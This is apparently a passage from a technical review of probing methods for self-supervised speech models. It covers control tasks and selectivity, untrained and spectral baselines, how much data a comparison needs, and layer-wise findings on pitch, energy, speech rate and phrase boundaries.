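An MLP probe with 100,000 parameters might do well because it memorises its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a way to measure a probe's capacity to memorise. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its vector in ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels. "Dog" might get the adverb label and would keep it wherever it appeared.

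The random labels have nothing to do with grammar. To predict them in new sentences, a probe has to recognise each word from its vector and remember the word's label from training. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
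| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, did not help. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units, training on fewer sentences, or choosing a suitable weight decay each made the probe much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes with hundreds of hidden units are needlessly large. However, on the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP with two hidden layers remained more accurate than the simplest probe, even after they tuned both for selectivity. They took this as a sign that simple functions cannot extract some of the information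 about sentence structure.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The researchers suggested that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps the probe guess the part of speech. Control tasks are still a standard recommendation, for instance in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which treats high selectivity as evidence that the representation encodes the property.

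### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers should ignore selectivity and always use the probe that performs best. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a feature F and a representation R, and any probe q gives a lower bound:

I(F; R) ≥ H(F) − H_q(F | R)

H(F) is the uncertainty about the feature before seeing the representation, and H_q(F | R) is the uncertainty that remains given the probe's predictions. For example, whether a frame's pitch is above or below the speaker's median has an uncertainty of 1 bit. If a linear probe leaves 0.6 bits and an MLP probe leaves 0.4, the representation contains at least 0.6 bits of information about relative pitch, and the linear probe's estimate of 0.4 was too low. A better probe always brings the estimate closer to the truth. On this view, a probe can predict the feature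 in new data only if the representation contains the information, so asking whether the representation encodes the feature or the probe has merely learned to predict it makes no sense.

I think this is right about the amount of information, but by the data-processing inequality, no speech model can add information about pitch that is missing from the recording. It can make pitch easier to extract, and only a restricted probe can measure that. An MLP probe is therefore better for testing whether a feature is present at all, and a linear probe for testing whether it is present in a simple form.

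Pimentel and colleagues proposed replacing control tasks with control functions, which remove some of the information from a representation. The difference in mutual information before and after shows how much the removed part contributed. Their function keeps only the word's identity and discards its context. For parts of speech, BERT's vectors gave a higher estimate than this control in only five of eleven languages. A useful control function for speech would keep only the speaker's identity, so the difference would show how much the representation reveals about pitch beyond who is talking. According to Belinkov, later work found that control tasks and control functions are almost equivalent in theory and practice.

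A more practical problem is that accuracy on a control task depends on the model's representations as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, gave each word a random part-of-speech label and trained probes on the language model GPT-2, then repeated the experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Accuracy fell from 69.6 to 45.7 per cent for an MLP probe and from 48.8 to 35.8 per cent for a linear one. It should have stayed the same if the control task measured only the probe's ability to memorise. The pretrained vectors evidently made it easier to tell words apart.

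Li and colleagues also tested a third method, which trains a short prefix for GPT-2 so that the model itself outputs the labels. It had the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 against 24.4 for the MLP probe and 40.8 for the linear one. But it learned the least on its own, judging by accuracy on the real task with the random model. It reached only 13.1 per cent, barely better than always guessing the most common label, while the MLP probe reached 47.9 per cent. Low selectivity can therefore mean either that a probe memorises well or that words are easy to identify from the representation. This makes selectivity more useful for comparing probes on one representation than for comparing representations.

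### A control task for pitch

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to use them elsewhere. Pitch is difficult because its values are continuous and it has no obvious equivalent of a word that keeps the same label each time it occurs. Finding that equivalent is harder than handling continuous values, which only requires measuring selectivity as a difference between two R² values instead of two accuracies.

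Shuffling the pitch values among all the recordings doesn't give a useful control task. A large probe could memorise the shuffled values of its training recordings, but this wouldn't help it predict the values of new ones. The expected R² on the test set would be zero or lower for a probe of any size, so subtracting it from the real score would leave that score unchanged or raise it.

Speakers are a better equivalent of words because the same speaker can appear in many recordings. If the real value for a recording is the speaker's average pitch plus a deviation,

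y = m_s + e

then the control value could be the average pitch of a randomly chosen other speaker:

y′ = m_π(s)

Here π is a random reordering of the speakers. For example, four speakers with averages of 110, 125, 200 and 220 Hz might be assigned 200, 110, 220 and 125 Hz, in that order, and each would keep the new value in every recording. The control values have the same range as the real averages but are unrelated to the speakers' voices. To predict them in other recordings by the same speakers, a probe has to identify each speaker and memorise the assigned value.

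If a probe reached an R² of 0.85 for real pitch and 0.60 for the control values, its selectivity would be 0.25, and it could clearly have got much of its real score by recognising speakers. Even a linear probe might not be selective here, because 1,024 weights are usually enough to give each of 100 speakers an arbitrary value. A single reordering of the speakers' averages can also resemble the real ones by chance. With ten speakers, the correlation between the real and reordered averages has a standard deviation of 0.33, so it is best to average results over many reorderings.

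The same method works for other things that recur. To check whether a probe recognises familiar paragraphs, a researcher could assign each paragraph a random speech rate. For F0 in single frames, phones could replace words, with every "a" given the same random value and every "m" another.

This control task is unnecessary when all the test speakers are new, because a probe cannot have memorized values for speakers who were not in its training data. Holding out speakers is simpler and gives a more useful score. I would use the control task mainly when a corpus has too few speakers to hold any out, as with the four non-native speakers in the study by Shah and colleagues.

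### Untrained models and plain spectral features

To test whether a model learned to represent a feature in pretraining, which control tasks do not test, researchers compare it with a copy that has the same architecture but random weights. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022) describes such a copy as a check on whether the architecture could explain the differences between layers. This is plausible for acoustic features. Even random filters respond more strongly to some frequencies than to others, and louder sounds produce larger outputs, so a good deal of information about pitch and energy may pass through an untrained network. If a probe does as well on the untrained copy as on the pretrained model, its score is not evidence that pretraining taught the model anything about the feature.

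Comparing a speech model with plain spectral features tests whether a neural network is necessary. *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (2023) compares HuBERT with the logarithm of the energy in 80 frequency bands, spaced to match human hearing. If a probe predicts a feature as well from these 80 numbers as from the model's representations, the model has not made that feature easier to extract. Band energy can be read almost directly from the spectral features, so a high score on a speech model shows only that the model has preserved the information. Speech rate is a harder test because the average spectrum of a recording does not directly show how quickly its sounds follow each other.

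The same work includes a HuBERT model pretrained on audio other than speech. Comparing it with ordinary HuBERT helps separate the effect of training on speech from that of training on sound in general. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) uses a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on acoustic scenes for the same purpose. When a probe reconstructed the grammatical links between words, its results on the speech-trained models eventually came closer to the true structure than to a simple chain of neighbouring words, while its results on the acoustic-scene model were closer to the chain.

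Differences in input size can distort these comparisons. A probe with 128 hidden units has 10,497 parameters for 80 spectral features but 98,561 for a 768-dimensional representation. With few recordings, the spectral features may score higher only because the smaller probe overfits less.

Equal scores do not prove that two representations contain the same information either. Hewitt and Liang also ran their probes on an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's basic word vectors. A linear probe reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on this network and 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer, but selectivity was only 20.6 for the untrained network, compared with 31.4 for the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang took this to mean that probes on the untrained network relied on recognising words, while probes on ELMo used something the model had learned from context.

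### How much data a comparison needs

Differences between probes, layers or baselines are often only a few percentage points, so researchers need to know whether their data can reveal them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed estimating the necessary amount from a small pilot study. The researcher runs both probes on the pilot data and takes half the difference between their accuracies as the largest acceptable error, ε. A formula from learning theory then gives the number of training examples:

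n = 2 × ln(2|𝓕| / δ) / ε²

|𝓕| is the number of different probes that the training could produce, and δ is the accepted probability of a larger error, which they set at one in 100 million. In one example, they compared BERT with a version they had damaged by training it on scrambled text. The accuracies in the pilot differed by 13.1 points, and the formula recommended 22,263 training examples.

They checked such recommendations by measuring statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference. The usual target is 0.8. For the damaged BERT, 1,024 training and 256 test examples were enough. For a comparison between BERT and simpler word vectors, most of the pilots led to recommendations of 158,000 to 374,000 training examples, although about 16,000 were enough. The recommendations varied a great deal because n depends on the square of a difference that a pilot measures imprecisely.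 One pilot for the same comparison found a difference of only 0.9 points and led to a recommendation of 4.6 million.

The formula's theoretical guarantee does not hold as Zhu and colleagues applied it. They assumed that each of a linear probe's D + 1 parameters can take 2³² values and counted 2³² × (D + 1) possible probes, but the correct count is 2³² raised to the power of D + 1. With that count, the recommendation for the damaged BERT would be about 8 million examples instead of 22,263. Their numbers are better understood as a rule of thumb that worked in a few experiments.

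Their test of power is more useful. It relies on McNemar's test, which considers only the examples that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If b and c are the numbers of such examples in each direction, the test computes

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose an MLP probe and a linear probe classify the same 434 test recordings. Only the MLP probe is right on 30 of them, and only the linear probe is right on 18. The MLP probe is 2.8 points more accurate, but McNemar's test gives χ² = 144 / 48 = 3.0, below the usual threshold of 3.84, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The test assumes independent examples, so it overstates significance when there are several recordings per speaker. It also does not apply to continuous features such as pitch. For those, a researcher could calculate the difference in squared error for each speaker and check whether it is consistent across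 speakers.

Some differences between probes are too small to be worth pursuing. When Zhu and colleagues compared a linear probe with an MLP probe of 20 hidden units on detecting swapped words, the accuracies differed by 0.7 to 2.2 points. They could not tell the probes apart even with 65,600 training and 16,400 test examples. They concluded that the comparison had collapsed, meaning that there was no real difference to find with more data.

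### Linear and MLP probes on the same speech

Recent work on speech has also found cases in which adding a hidden layer to the probe doesn't help. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), which studies how audio-language models encode the tone and manner of speech, compares linear probes with MLP probes of 256 hidden units at 19 important layers in four models. The MLP probes scored between 4.1 points lower and 0.4 points higher than the linear probes, and 1 point lower on average. An MLP can represent every function that a linear probe can, so the lower scores must come from overfitting or imperfect training.

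The advantage can be larger for fine distinctions, as Vigneaux and Cole (2026) found for intonation in *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes*. They probed Mimi, a codec that compresses speech into 12.5 vectors per second for spoken dialogue systems. Their 4,656 recordings contained eight tunes, the pitch patterns at the end of an English phrase that distinguish questions from statements, among other things. Earlier experiments had shown that speakers and listeners reliably distinguish five groups of these tunes.

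The probes took a weighted average of the vectors in the final word, reduced it with PCA and classified the result. The end of the word might matter more than the beginning, so the researchers used the search program Optuna to choose the weighting, along with the number of PCA components, the learning rate, the batch size and the length of training. They ran a separate search for each type of probe and each classification task, and kept 15 per cent of the recordings for validation and another 15 per cent for testing.

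Linear probes reached accuracies of 0.74 to 0.89 on three two-way distinctions, such as rising against falling tunes, but only 0.45 on the five groups. Nonlinear probes improved the two-way results by at most 4.8 per cent and the five-way result by 24.4 per cent. If these are relative improvements, like the others in the paper, accuracy on the five groups rose to about 0.56, still far below human performance. The codec therefore seems to represent pitch direction almost linearly and finer differences in a more complicated way.

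The test may have been somewhat easy, since Vigneaux and Cole do not mention keeping speakers separate between training and test data, and only 30 people produced nearly all the recordings. They also chose the settings using Mimi's vectors from before the final compression step, then reused them for the compressed versions, which consistently scored no higher. This favoured the earlier vectors and may explain some of the gap.

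The choice of probe can change which model ranks first. In *S-JEPA* (2026), which introduces the speech model S-JEPA, a linear probe's phoneme accuracy is 86.1 per cent on WavLM, 84.8 on HuBERT and 82.8 on S-JEPA. With an MLP probe, the figures are 87.5, 86.5 and 88.0, which moves S-JEPA from last place to first. In *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023) also found that rankings of speech models changed significantly with the architecture of the network on top, and they argued for evaluating larger ones.

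Rankings of layers within a model may be more stable. To check their phoneme results, Tanibata and colleagues removed the hidden layer from their MLP probe and repeated the experiment on HuBERT at three points in its training. With both probes, phonemes were easiest to identify in layer 5 after 250,000 training steps and in layer 9 after 500,000 and 650,000. From 250,000 to 650,000 steps, the average F1 in the top three layers rose from 0.61 to 0.74 with the MLP probe and from 0.56 to 0.72 with the linear one. The MLP's extra capacity therefore cannot explain the shift to higher layers. They did not repeat the check for pitch or stress, so the best layers for those features might still depend on the probe.

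## What probes have found about pitch, energy, speech rate and phrasing

The layer that looks best for pitch depends on how researchers define pitch. In most models, F0 in hertz is easiest to read from the first layers, but the middle layers are slightly better for predicting whether a frame's pitch is high or low for that speaker. Results for energy, speech rate and phrasing also depend heavily on how researchers define the target.

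### Pitch in hertz and pitch within a speaker's range

Tanibata and colleagues tested both definitions on the same recordings. They pretrained wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT and saved copies of the networks from step 100 to step 650,000, so they could probe all 12 layers at many points in training. HuBERT was trained in two stages, the first lasting 250,000 steps and the second 400,000.

At every point in training, layer 1 gave the best predictions of F0 in hertz. The R² of the lowest layers rose from about 0.82 after 10,000 steps to a final 0.89 for HuBERT and 0.92 for wav2vec 2.0. F0 became harder to predict from the middle layers. The average R² for layers 5 to 8 of HuBERT fell from 0.85 at the end of the first stage to 0.78 at the end of the second, and the middle layers of wav2vec 2.0 finished between 0.68 and 0.77.

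For relative pitch, the best layers were layer 5 of wav2vec 2.0 and layer 7 of HuBERT, with an F1 of about 0.85, but all 12 layers scored between 0.80 and 0.86. After only 100 training steps, the best layer already reached 0.74. Guessing would give about 0.5, so roughly two thirds of the final advantage over guessing probably comes from the architecture and the input rather than from training.

A frame at 150 Hz is high for a man with a median of 115 Hz and low for a woman with a median of 200 Hz, so a probe for relative pitch needs some information about the speaker as well as F0. Gender alone would help a great deal. Suppose that the medians of speakers of the same gender have a standard deviation of 2 semitones, and that each speaker's frames vary around the median with a standard deviation of 3. A probe that knew the exact pitch and the speaker's gender, but nothing else about the voice,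 would label this share of frames correctly:

1 − arccos(3 / √(2² + 3²)) / π = 0.81

Any layer that contains both F0 and gender could score around 0.8. Only the few points above that in the middle layers suggest more detailed information about each speaker's pitch range.

Everson and Ostendorf (2026), in *Privacy-preserving Prosody Representation Learning*, used a linear probe to predict the logarithm of F0 from HuBERT's final layer. To separate errors in a voice's overall pitch level from errors in the shape of its contour, they calculated the mean squared error twice, first normally and then after shifting the true and predicted contours to an average of zero. For example, if a voice goes from 200 to 220 Hz and back, and the probe predicts 160, 176 and 160 Hz, every prediction is 20 per cent too low. The normal error is 0.05, but the shifted error is zero because the shape is right.

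HuBERT's pitch error was 0.056, but shifting its predictions to the correct overall level reduced the error to 0.011, so about 80 per cent of the error came from getting that level wrong. If the researchers used natural logarithms, the shift reduced the typical error from 4.1 semitones to 1.8. The final layer seems to preserve the melody of an utterance much better than the usual pitch of the voice.

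*On the Utility of Self-Supervised Models for Prosody-Related Tasks* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2022) tested how well 15 speech models predict pitch and energy, a task from the early benchmark SUPERB-prosody. The researchers froze each model, combined its layers with learned weights and fitted a linear probe to the frames. All 15 models beat a set of 240 spectral features at predicting energy, and 14 beat it at predicting pitch.

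Several models also came closer to the target pitch values than REAPER, a dedicated pitch tracker. But the targets came from another tracker, pYAAPT, and the probes were trained on its output, so they could learn to reproduce its tendencies, including its errors, in a way REAPER could not. The result therefore does not show that the models track pitch better than REAPER.

The benchmark also includes predicting pitch and energy up to a second ahead, with the future audio hidden from the model. For the base version of HuBERT, moving the target from 0.12 to 1 second ahead raised the pitch error only from 0.029 to 0.042, but the energy error from 0.39 to 1.42. This is probably because a speaker's usual pitch stays the same, so a probe can do fairly well by predicting it, while energy rises and falls with every syllable. Using HuBERT's final layer alone, the error for the current pitch is 0.056,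 which is higher than the 0.042 for predicting pitch a second ahead from all the layers together. This is further evidence that the final layer has lost much of the information about the speaker's usual pitch.

Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026), in *INSIDESSL*, fitted linear F0 probes to each layer of several models and found the best results in the early layers. In HuBERT and WavLM, the scores then decline gradually, and pitch is still partly decodable at the last layer. In data2vec, which learns to predict the continuous vectors of a second network instead of discrete labels, the scores fall sharply from about the third layer. In wav2vec 2.0, they drop markedly near the last layer.

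They also tested the models without a probe, by distorting recordings and measuring how easily each frame's vector could be matched with its distorted counterpart. When they shifted the pitch by up to four semitones, matching became easier in WavLM's deeper layers. This means the vectors there depend less on pitch, as the probe results would suggest. In wav2vec 2.0, matching became harder again in the last two layers, but this happened with every kind of distortion, so it is weak evidence about pitch in particular.

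### Stress, accent and tone

Pitch also helps to signal categories such as lexical stress, Mandarin tones and the pitch accents that make some words in an English phrase stand out. *A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models* (de la Fuente and Jurafsky, 2024) compared two 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 models, one pretrained on English and one on Mandarin. Linear probes predicted stress, tone and pitch accents best in or just after the layers where they predicted F0 in hertz worst. The F0 score was lowest in layer 7, apart from a further dip in layer 11 of the English model. The probes predicted English stress best from layer 8 of the English model, pitch accents from layer 9, and Mandarin tone from layer 8 of the Mandarin model.

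At the output of the convolutional encoder, the English and Mandarin models did about equally well on English stress, English accents and tone. In the transformer layers, the English model improved more on stress and accents, and the Mandarin model improved more on tone. This difference helps to rule out a purely acoustic explanation, because the language of the training data should not have mattered if the architecture alone made these categories easier to read.

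But the probes may have relied partly on word identity. Stress and tone belong to particular words, so a probe that can identify a frame's word can often predict both without using pitch. When de la Fuente and Jurafsky tested models fine-tuned to transcribe speech, scores rose mainly in the last four layers, and more for stress and tone than for accents. English spelling does not mark stress and Chinese characters do not mark tone, so the improvement probably came from better word recognition. The researchers suggest controlling for word identity in future work.

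Tanibata and colleagues got their best scores for stress from layer 7 of HuBERT and layer 8 of wav2vec 2.0. After 50,000 training steps, wav2vec 2.0 had almost reached its final score, with an F1 of 0.87, while HuBERT's F1 was 0.75 and would rise by another 0.12. In the top two layers of the fully trained wav2vec 2.0, F1 dropped to 0.64. These numbers come from only ten speakers, but the drop is far larger than the differences between neighbouring layers in the rest of the network.

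Tanibata and colleagues found that F0 and phoneme boundaries could be decoded early in training and from low layers. Decoding of stress and relative pitch improved more slowly, and decoding of phoneme identity improved throughout training. They had expected prosody to emerge before individual speech sounds, as it seems to in infants, but concluded that the order depends on how directly a feature can be read from the sound, not on whether it is prosodic. The evidence is limited to one training run per model, on English read speech.

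### Average energy and speech rate in 11 models

In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues probed embeddings averaged over whole recordings. They tested 11 models from the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and UniSpeech-SAT families. UniSpeech-SAT is designed to preserve information about the speaker. They trained an MLP probe with 500 hidden units on the averaged embeddings of 212,400 English recordings from TextrolSpeech, a dataset that labels each recording's pitch, tempo and energy as low, normal or high.

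For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on five models built only to recognise speakers. Each of these models outputs one vector per recording, called a speaker embedding. The table gives the range across models.

| Label | Best layers of the speech models | Test accuracy (%) | Validation accuracy (%) | Speaker embeddings, validation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pitch | 0 or 1 | 93.5–96.0 | 92.0–93.3 | 83.7–86.3 |
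| Tempo | 9 to 11 of 12; 15 or 24 of 24; 48 of 48 | 84.5–89.5 | 82.2–87.7 | 67.5–68.7 |
| Energy | 1 to 3 in eight models; 7, 11 and 12 in the others | 68.5–77.0 | 66.0–72.0 | 64.6–67.4 |

The validation figures are more reliable than the test figures because the validation set has 23,603 recordings, compared with only 200 in the test set. The standard error on the test set is about 1.5 points for pitch and 3 for energy. The researchers also chose which layer to report by its test accuracy. WavLM-Large ranks first for energy on the test set, at 77.0 per cent, but the same layer ranks seventh on the validation set, at 67.8 per cent. For pitch, the 11 models are within 1.3 points of each other on the validation set, so there is little reason to prefer one over another.

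Neither set tests the probes on new voices, because the same recordings were also used to test whether a probe could identify speakers it had heard in training. The speaker embeddings reach about 85 per cent on pitch, which gives some idea of how well a probe could do just by recognising speakers. The speech models score at least 5.7 points higher than the embeddings on pitch and 13.5 points higher on tempo.

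Chiu and colleagues conclude that speech models capture changing prosody better than speaker embeddings do. Their results support this for tempo and pitch, but speech models have hardly any advantage for energy. The best speaker embedding scores 67.4 per cent on energy, higher than four of the 11 speech models.

The low scores for energy may come from how the audio was prepared. Baevski and colleagues designed wav2vec 2.0 for waveforms rescaled to a variance of 1, which makes a loud recording and a quiet copy of it identical. If Chiu and colleagues rescaled their audio this way, they removed the average loudness before the first layer, and the probes' predictions had to rely on other signs, such as a tense voice or the sound of a particular corpus. Rescaling preserves the rises and falls in loudness within a recording. This would explain why the frame-by-frame energy predictions in SUPERB-prosody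 were much better than the spectral baseline, while average energy was the hardest label in Chiu and colleagues' study.

The three-level labels make scores difficult to compare between features. A probe with small errors misclassifies only recordings whose values are close to a cut-off, so its accuracy depends on how many such recordings there are. Average pitch tends to form two clusters, one for men and one for women. If a cut-off falls in the gap between them, the task is easier because few recordings are close to it. Speech rate has no such gap. The paper also does not report the share of recordings in each category. If 60 per cent had a normal tempo, for example, a probe could score 60 per cent without using the representation, and the speaker embeddings' 68 per cent would be a small gain.

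An average over frames may reveal speech rate because frames at the boundary between two phones look different from frames in the middle of a phone. With 50 frames per second, about 20 per cent of frames contain a boundary at 10 phones per second, and about 30 per cent do at 15 phones per second. A dimension that was 1 at boundaries and 0 elsewhere would average 0.2 at the slower rate and 0.3 at the faster one. But this does not explain why probes recover tempo best from such late layers, because phone boundaries are about equally easy to detect in every layer.

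### Phrase boundaries

Phone boundaries are much more common than phrase boundaries, so a random guess is more likely to be counted as correct. Tanibata and colleagues counted a predicted phone boundary as correct if it fell within one frame, or 20 milliseconds, of a real one. The best F1 was 0.76 for HuBERT and 0.79 for wav2vec 2.0, with little difference between layers. But if speech has 12 phone boundaries per second, about 56 per cent of randomly chosen frames are that close to one. The scores of 0.65 to 0.68 after 100 training steps are therefore not far above guessing.

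*Detection of Prosodic Boundaries in Speech Using Wav2Vec 2.0* (Kunešová and Řezáčková, 2022) uses Czech news recordings in which a phrase boundary occurs about every 1.8 seconds. A random guess would fall within 100 milliseconds of a boundary only about 11 per cent of the time, so a detector with an F1 of 0.8 does much better than guessing, even with a tolerance of 500 milliseconds.

Everson and Ostendorf report the clearest result from a frozen model. They used recordings of seven American radio announcers that experts had annotated with ToBI, a system that rates the break after each word from 0 to 4. They trained a classifier to detect breaks of 4, which mark the end of a full intonational phrase and followed about 13 per cent of the words. The classifier was given the positions of the word boundaries and used HuBERT's final-layer frames within 100 milliseconds of each one. A small trained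 attention step combined the frames on each side of the boundary.

A classifier reached an F1 of 0.79 with HuBERT's features and 0.49 with four numbers per frame: the probability of voicing, F0 relative to the speaker's average, the change in F0 and a measure of spectral slope. HuBERT had one advantage in this comparison, because its transformer had already mixed in information from the rest of the recording, including any long pause or slow syllable outside the 200-millisecond window, while the other four features described only the window.

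Some phrase breaks are predictable from the wording, so the score does not show that HuBERT represents phrasing separately from words. Everson and Ostendorf trained their own model on an estimate of the signal from the vocal folds, filtered to remove everything above 1 kHz, which makes the words harder to recognise. It still reached 0.82, so a model can detect phrase boundaries well with little information about the words. It is unclear whether HuBERT does the same. Each announcer appeared in both the training and test data, so neither score shows how well the classifiers would work on a new voice.

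Higher scores exist for models that researchers fine-tuned to detect boundaries, but these are evidence about what a model can learn, not about what its frozen representations contain. Zhai and Hasegawa-Johnson (2023), in *Wav2ToBI*, fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on the same radio corpus. They added F0 to its output because they suspected that the model does not represent it well there, and put a recurrent network on top. Their system had to find the boundaries in time without knowing where words ended. The F1 depended almost entirely on the tolerance:

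| Allowed distance from the labelled boundary | F1, gradual training target | F1, flat training target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same 20 ms frame | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 40 ms | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 80 ms | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 100 ms | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The gradual target rose to 1 over the 200 milliseconds before a boundary and fell back to zero over the next 200, while the flat target stayed at 1 throughout. Judged only by the strictest tolerance, the system would seem to barely work. The broad tolerance is reasonable because a lengthened syllable or a pause does not place the boundary at a single correct moment.

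Zhai and Hasegawa-Johnson also cite an F1 of 0.79, the same as frozen HuBERT's, for an earlier convolutional network that used conventional acoustic features and word timings on part of the same corpus. HuBERT's large lead over four simple features therefore does not mean that phrase detection requires a self-supervised model. But on a different corpus, with other speakers giving directions, the fine-tuned system's F1 fell only from 0.85 to 0.79, while the convolutional network's fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

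Measured accuracy also depends on which breaks count as correct. Kunešová and Řezáčková fine-tuned a Czech wav2vec 2.0 model on 42 minutes of news and tested it on each of 12 speakers in turn, leaving that speaker out of the training data. For boundaries within sentences, F1 was 0.83 overall and ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 between speakers. In their first experiments, about two thirds of the false detections fell on intermediate boundaries, weaker breaks that experts had also marked but where the evaluation counted detections as errors. If the same share applied to the final within-sentence results, accepting those breaks would raise precision from 82 to about 94 per cent.

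Distinguishing full boundaries from intermediate ones is much harder. Zhai and Hasegawa-Johnson trained their system to detect both, and when they tested it on the directions, F1 was 0.62 for full boundaries and 0.16 for intermediate ones.

### Energy in frequency bands

Few studies have probed speech models for energy in specific frequency bands. The reading study found correlations between single dimensions and several band-energy features, but most other work uses total energy or a single number for the whole spectrum. *Do WaveNets Dream of Acoustic Waves?* (2018) is one of the few direct tests, though it examines WaveNet, which generates audio one sample at a time and is not one of the speech models discussed here. Energies predicted from WaveNet's hidden layers correlated with the true values at more than 0.9 for bands below 1 kHz, in all but the first few layers. Above 1 kHz, the correlations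 started low and rose in steps through the network, so a single score for band energy would have hidden the difference between low and high bands.

For wav2vec, the closest evidence comes from artificial sounds. In *Opening the Black Box of wav2vec Feature Encoder*, Choi and Yeo (2022) fed the convolutional encoder sums of sine waves, which let them control every frequency and amplitude. The encoder's output reflected F0, formants and amplitude much as a spectrogram does, and similar sounds got similar vectors. Band energy should therefore be easy to read from this output, at least for simple sounds. The experiment did not cover the transformer layers.

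Other studies use measures of spectral balance, such as the rolloff point or the spectral centroid. These are poor substitutes for band energies. For example, a sound with all its energy at 2 kHz has the same centroid as one with half its energy at 1 kHz and half at 3 kHz.

The studies also disagree about where spectral balance is clearest. *Phone and speaker spatial organization in self-supervised speech representations* (2023) compares the vectors for vowels with their F0 and spectral centroid, using a measure of whether two descriptions place the same sounds close together. In WavLM, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec, the similarity was highest in the early layers and then declined. However, the analysis treats F0 and the centroid as a pair, so it cannot show which of them accounts for the decline. When Janse van Rensburg and colleagues looked for the best principal component in each layer,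 most voice characteristics were clearest in the early layers, but in HuBERT the rolloff point was clearest in the middle layers.

A later peak also appears in WavLM's base version. In *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection*, Mallat, Panariello and colleagues (2026) applied canonical correlation analysis to a mixture of genuine and synthetic speech. This method finds the weighted sum of a layer's values and the weighted sum of acoustic features that correlate most strongly with each other. They report that most of the 17 features they included had their strongest correlations around layer 7, with 0.96 for the spectral centroid and 0.91 for rolloff. The correlations for jitter, shimmer and the harmonic-to-noise ratio instead rose steadily, from about 0.5 at the input to about 0.9 in layer 12.

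Mallat and colleagues describe scoring each feature by its squared correlation with a single weighted sum per layer, chosen to best match the 17 features as a group, so their curves probably don't show how decodable each feature is. If the sum resembles the spectral centroid in layer 7 and voice quality in layer 12, the centroid's score falls in layer 12 even if a separate probe could still predict the centroid perfectly there.

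The reported values also imply that the features were hard to tell apart. If one sum has a squared correlation of 0.96 with the centroid and 0.70 with a formant, the correlation between the centroid and the formant must be at least 0.71, positive or negative. A more direct test would be to predict the energy of each band separately, from every layer, and compare the results with those from a spectrogram.

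### Which layer patterns recur

The most consistent finding is that F0 in hertz is clearest in the layers near the input. Five quite different methods support this for most models, and two do not.

| Method | Models | Where pitch was clearest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLP probes on frames (Tanibata and colleagues) | HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 | Layer 1 |
| Linear probes on frames (Sadok and Alameda-Pineda) | Several, including WavLM and data2vec | Early layers |
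| MLP probes on pooled embeddings (Chiu and colleagues) | 11 models | Layers 0 and 1 |
| Learned layer weights (Lin, Feng and colleagues) | 12-layer models | First few layers, but the last layer in Mockingjay |
| Similarity between vowels (*Phone and speaker spatial organization in self-supervised speech representations*) | WavLM, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, data2vec | Initial layers |
| Best single principal component (Janse van Rensburg and colleagues) | WavLM | Rises and falls across layers |
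| One weighted sum for 17 features (Mallat and colleagues) | WavLM Base | Around layer 7 |

Both exceptions score pitch by how well it matches one direction in each layer. That direction is not chosen to predict pitch, so a low score does not mean that pitch is hard to decode. The exceptions are therefore compatible with the probe results, even though the layer numbers conflict.

Mockingjay is a different kind of exception. It is pretrained to reconstruct the spectral features of masked frames, so its last layers need to contain acoustic detail that HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 can discard. The early peak for pitch in those two models results from what they learn to predict and is not a general property of deep networks.

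Speech rate tends to peak in later layers than pitch. Chiu and colleagues found this in all 11 models, and Shah and colleagues' words-per-second probes did best in layer 8 of wav2vec 2.0. The depth varies a lot, even between models of the same size. Speech rate peaked in layer 15 of the large WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 models, but in the last layer of the large HuBERT. The peaks for stress, pitch accents and tone are more consistent. They fall in layers 7 to 9 of 12-layer models when the pretraining language matches the test language.

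Small differences between neighbouring layers mean little in any of these studies. At one point in Tanibata and colleagues' training runs, the best layer led by less than 0.002. The best layer for average energy ranged from 1 to 12, so there is no stable pattern. Researchers have yet to establish a pattern for phrase boundaries, because Everson and Ostendorf used only HuBERT's final layer and the two Wav2Vec-based detectors use a fine-tuned network, with no comparison of its frozen layers.

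## Features that vary together

A probe for one feature can succeed by relying on another that varies with it. Women's voices are higher than men's on average, so a probe can predict average pitch fairly well from gender alone, and the same principal component of WavLM matched both pitch and gender. Speech rate and phrasing may also vary together. Vaidya and colleagues suspected that the fast readers in their data also paused in the right places.

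### How a probe for phrasing can rely on speech rate

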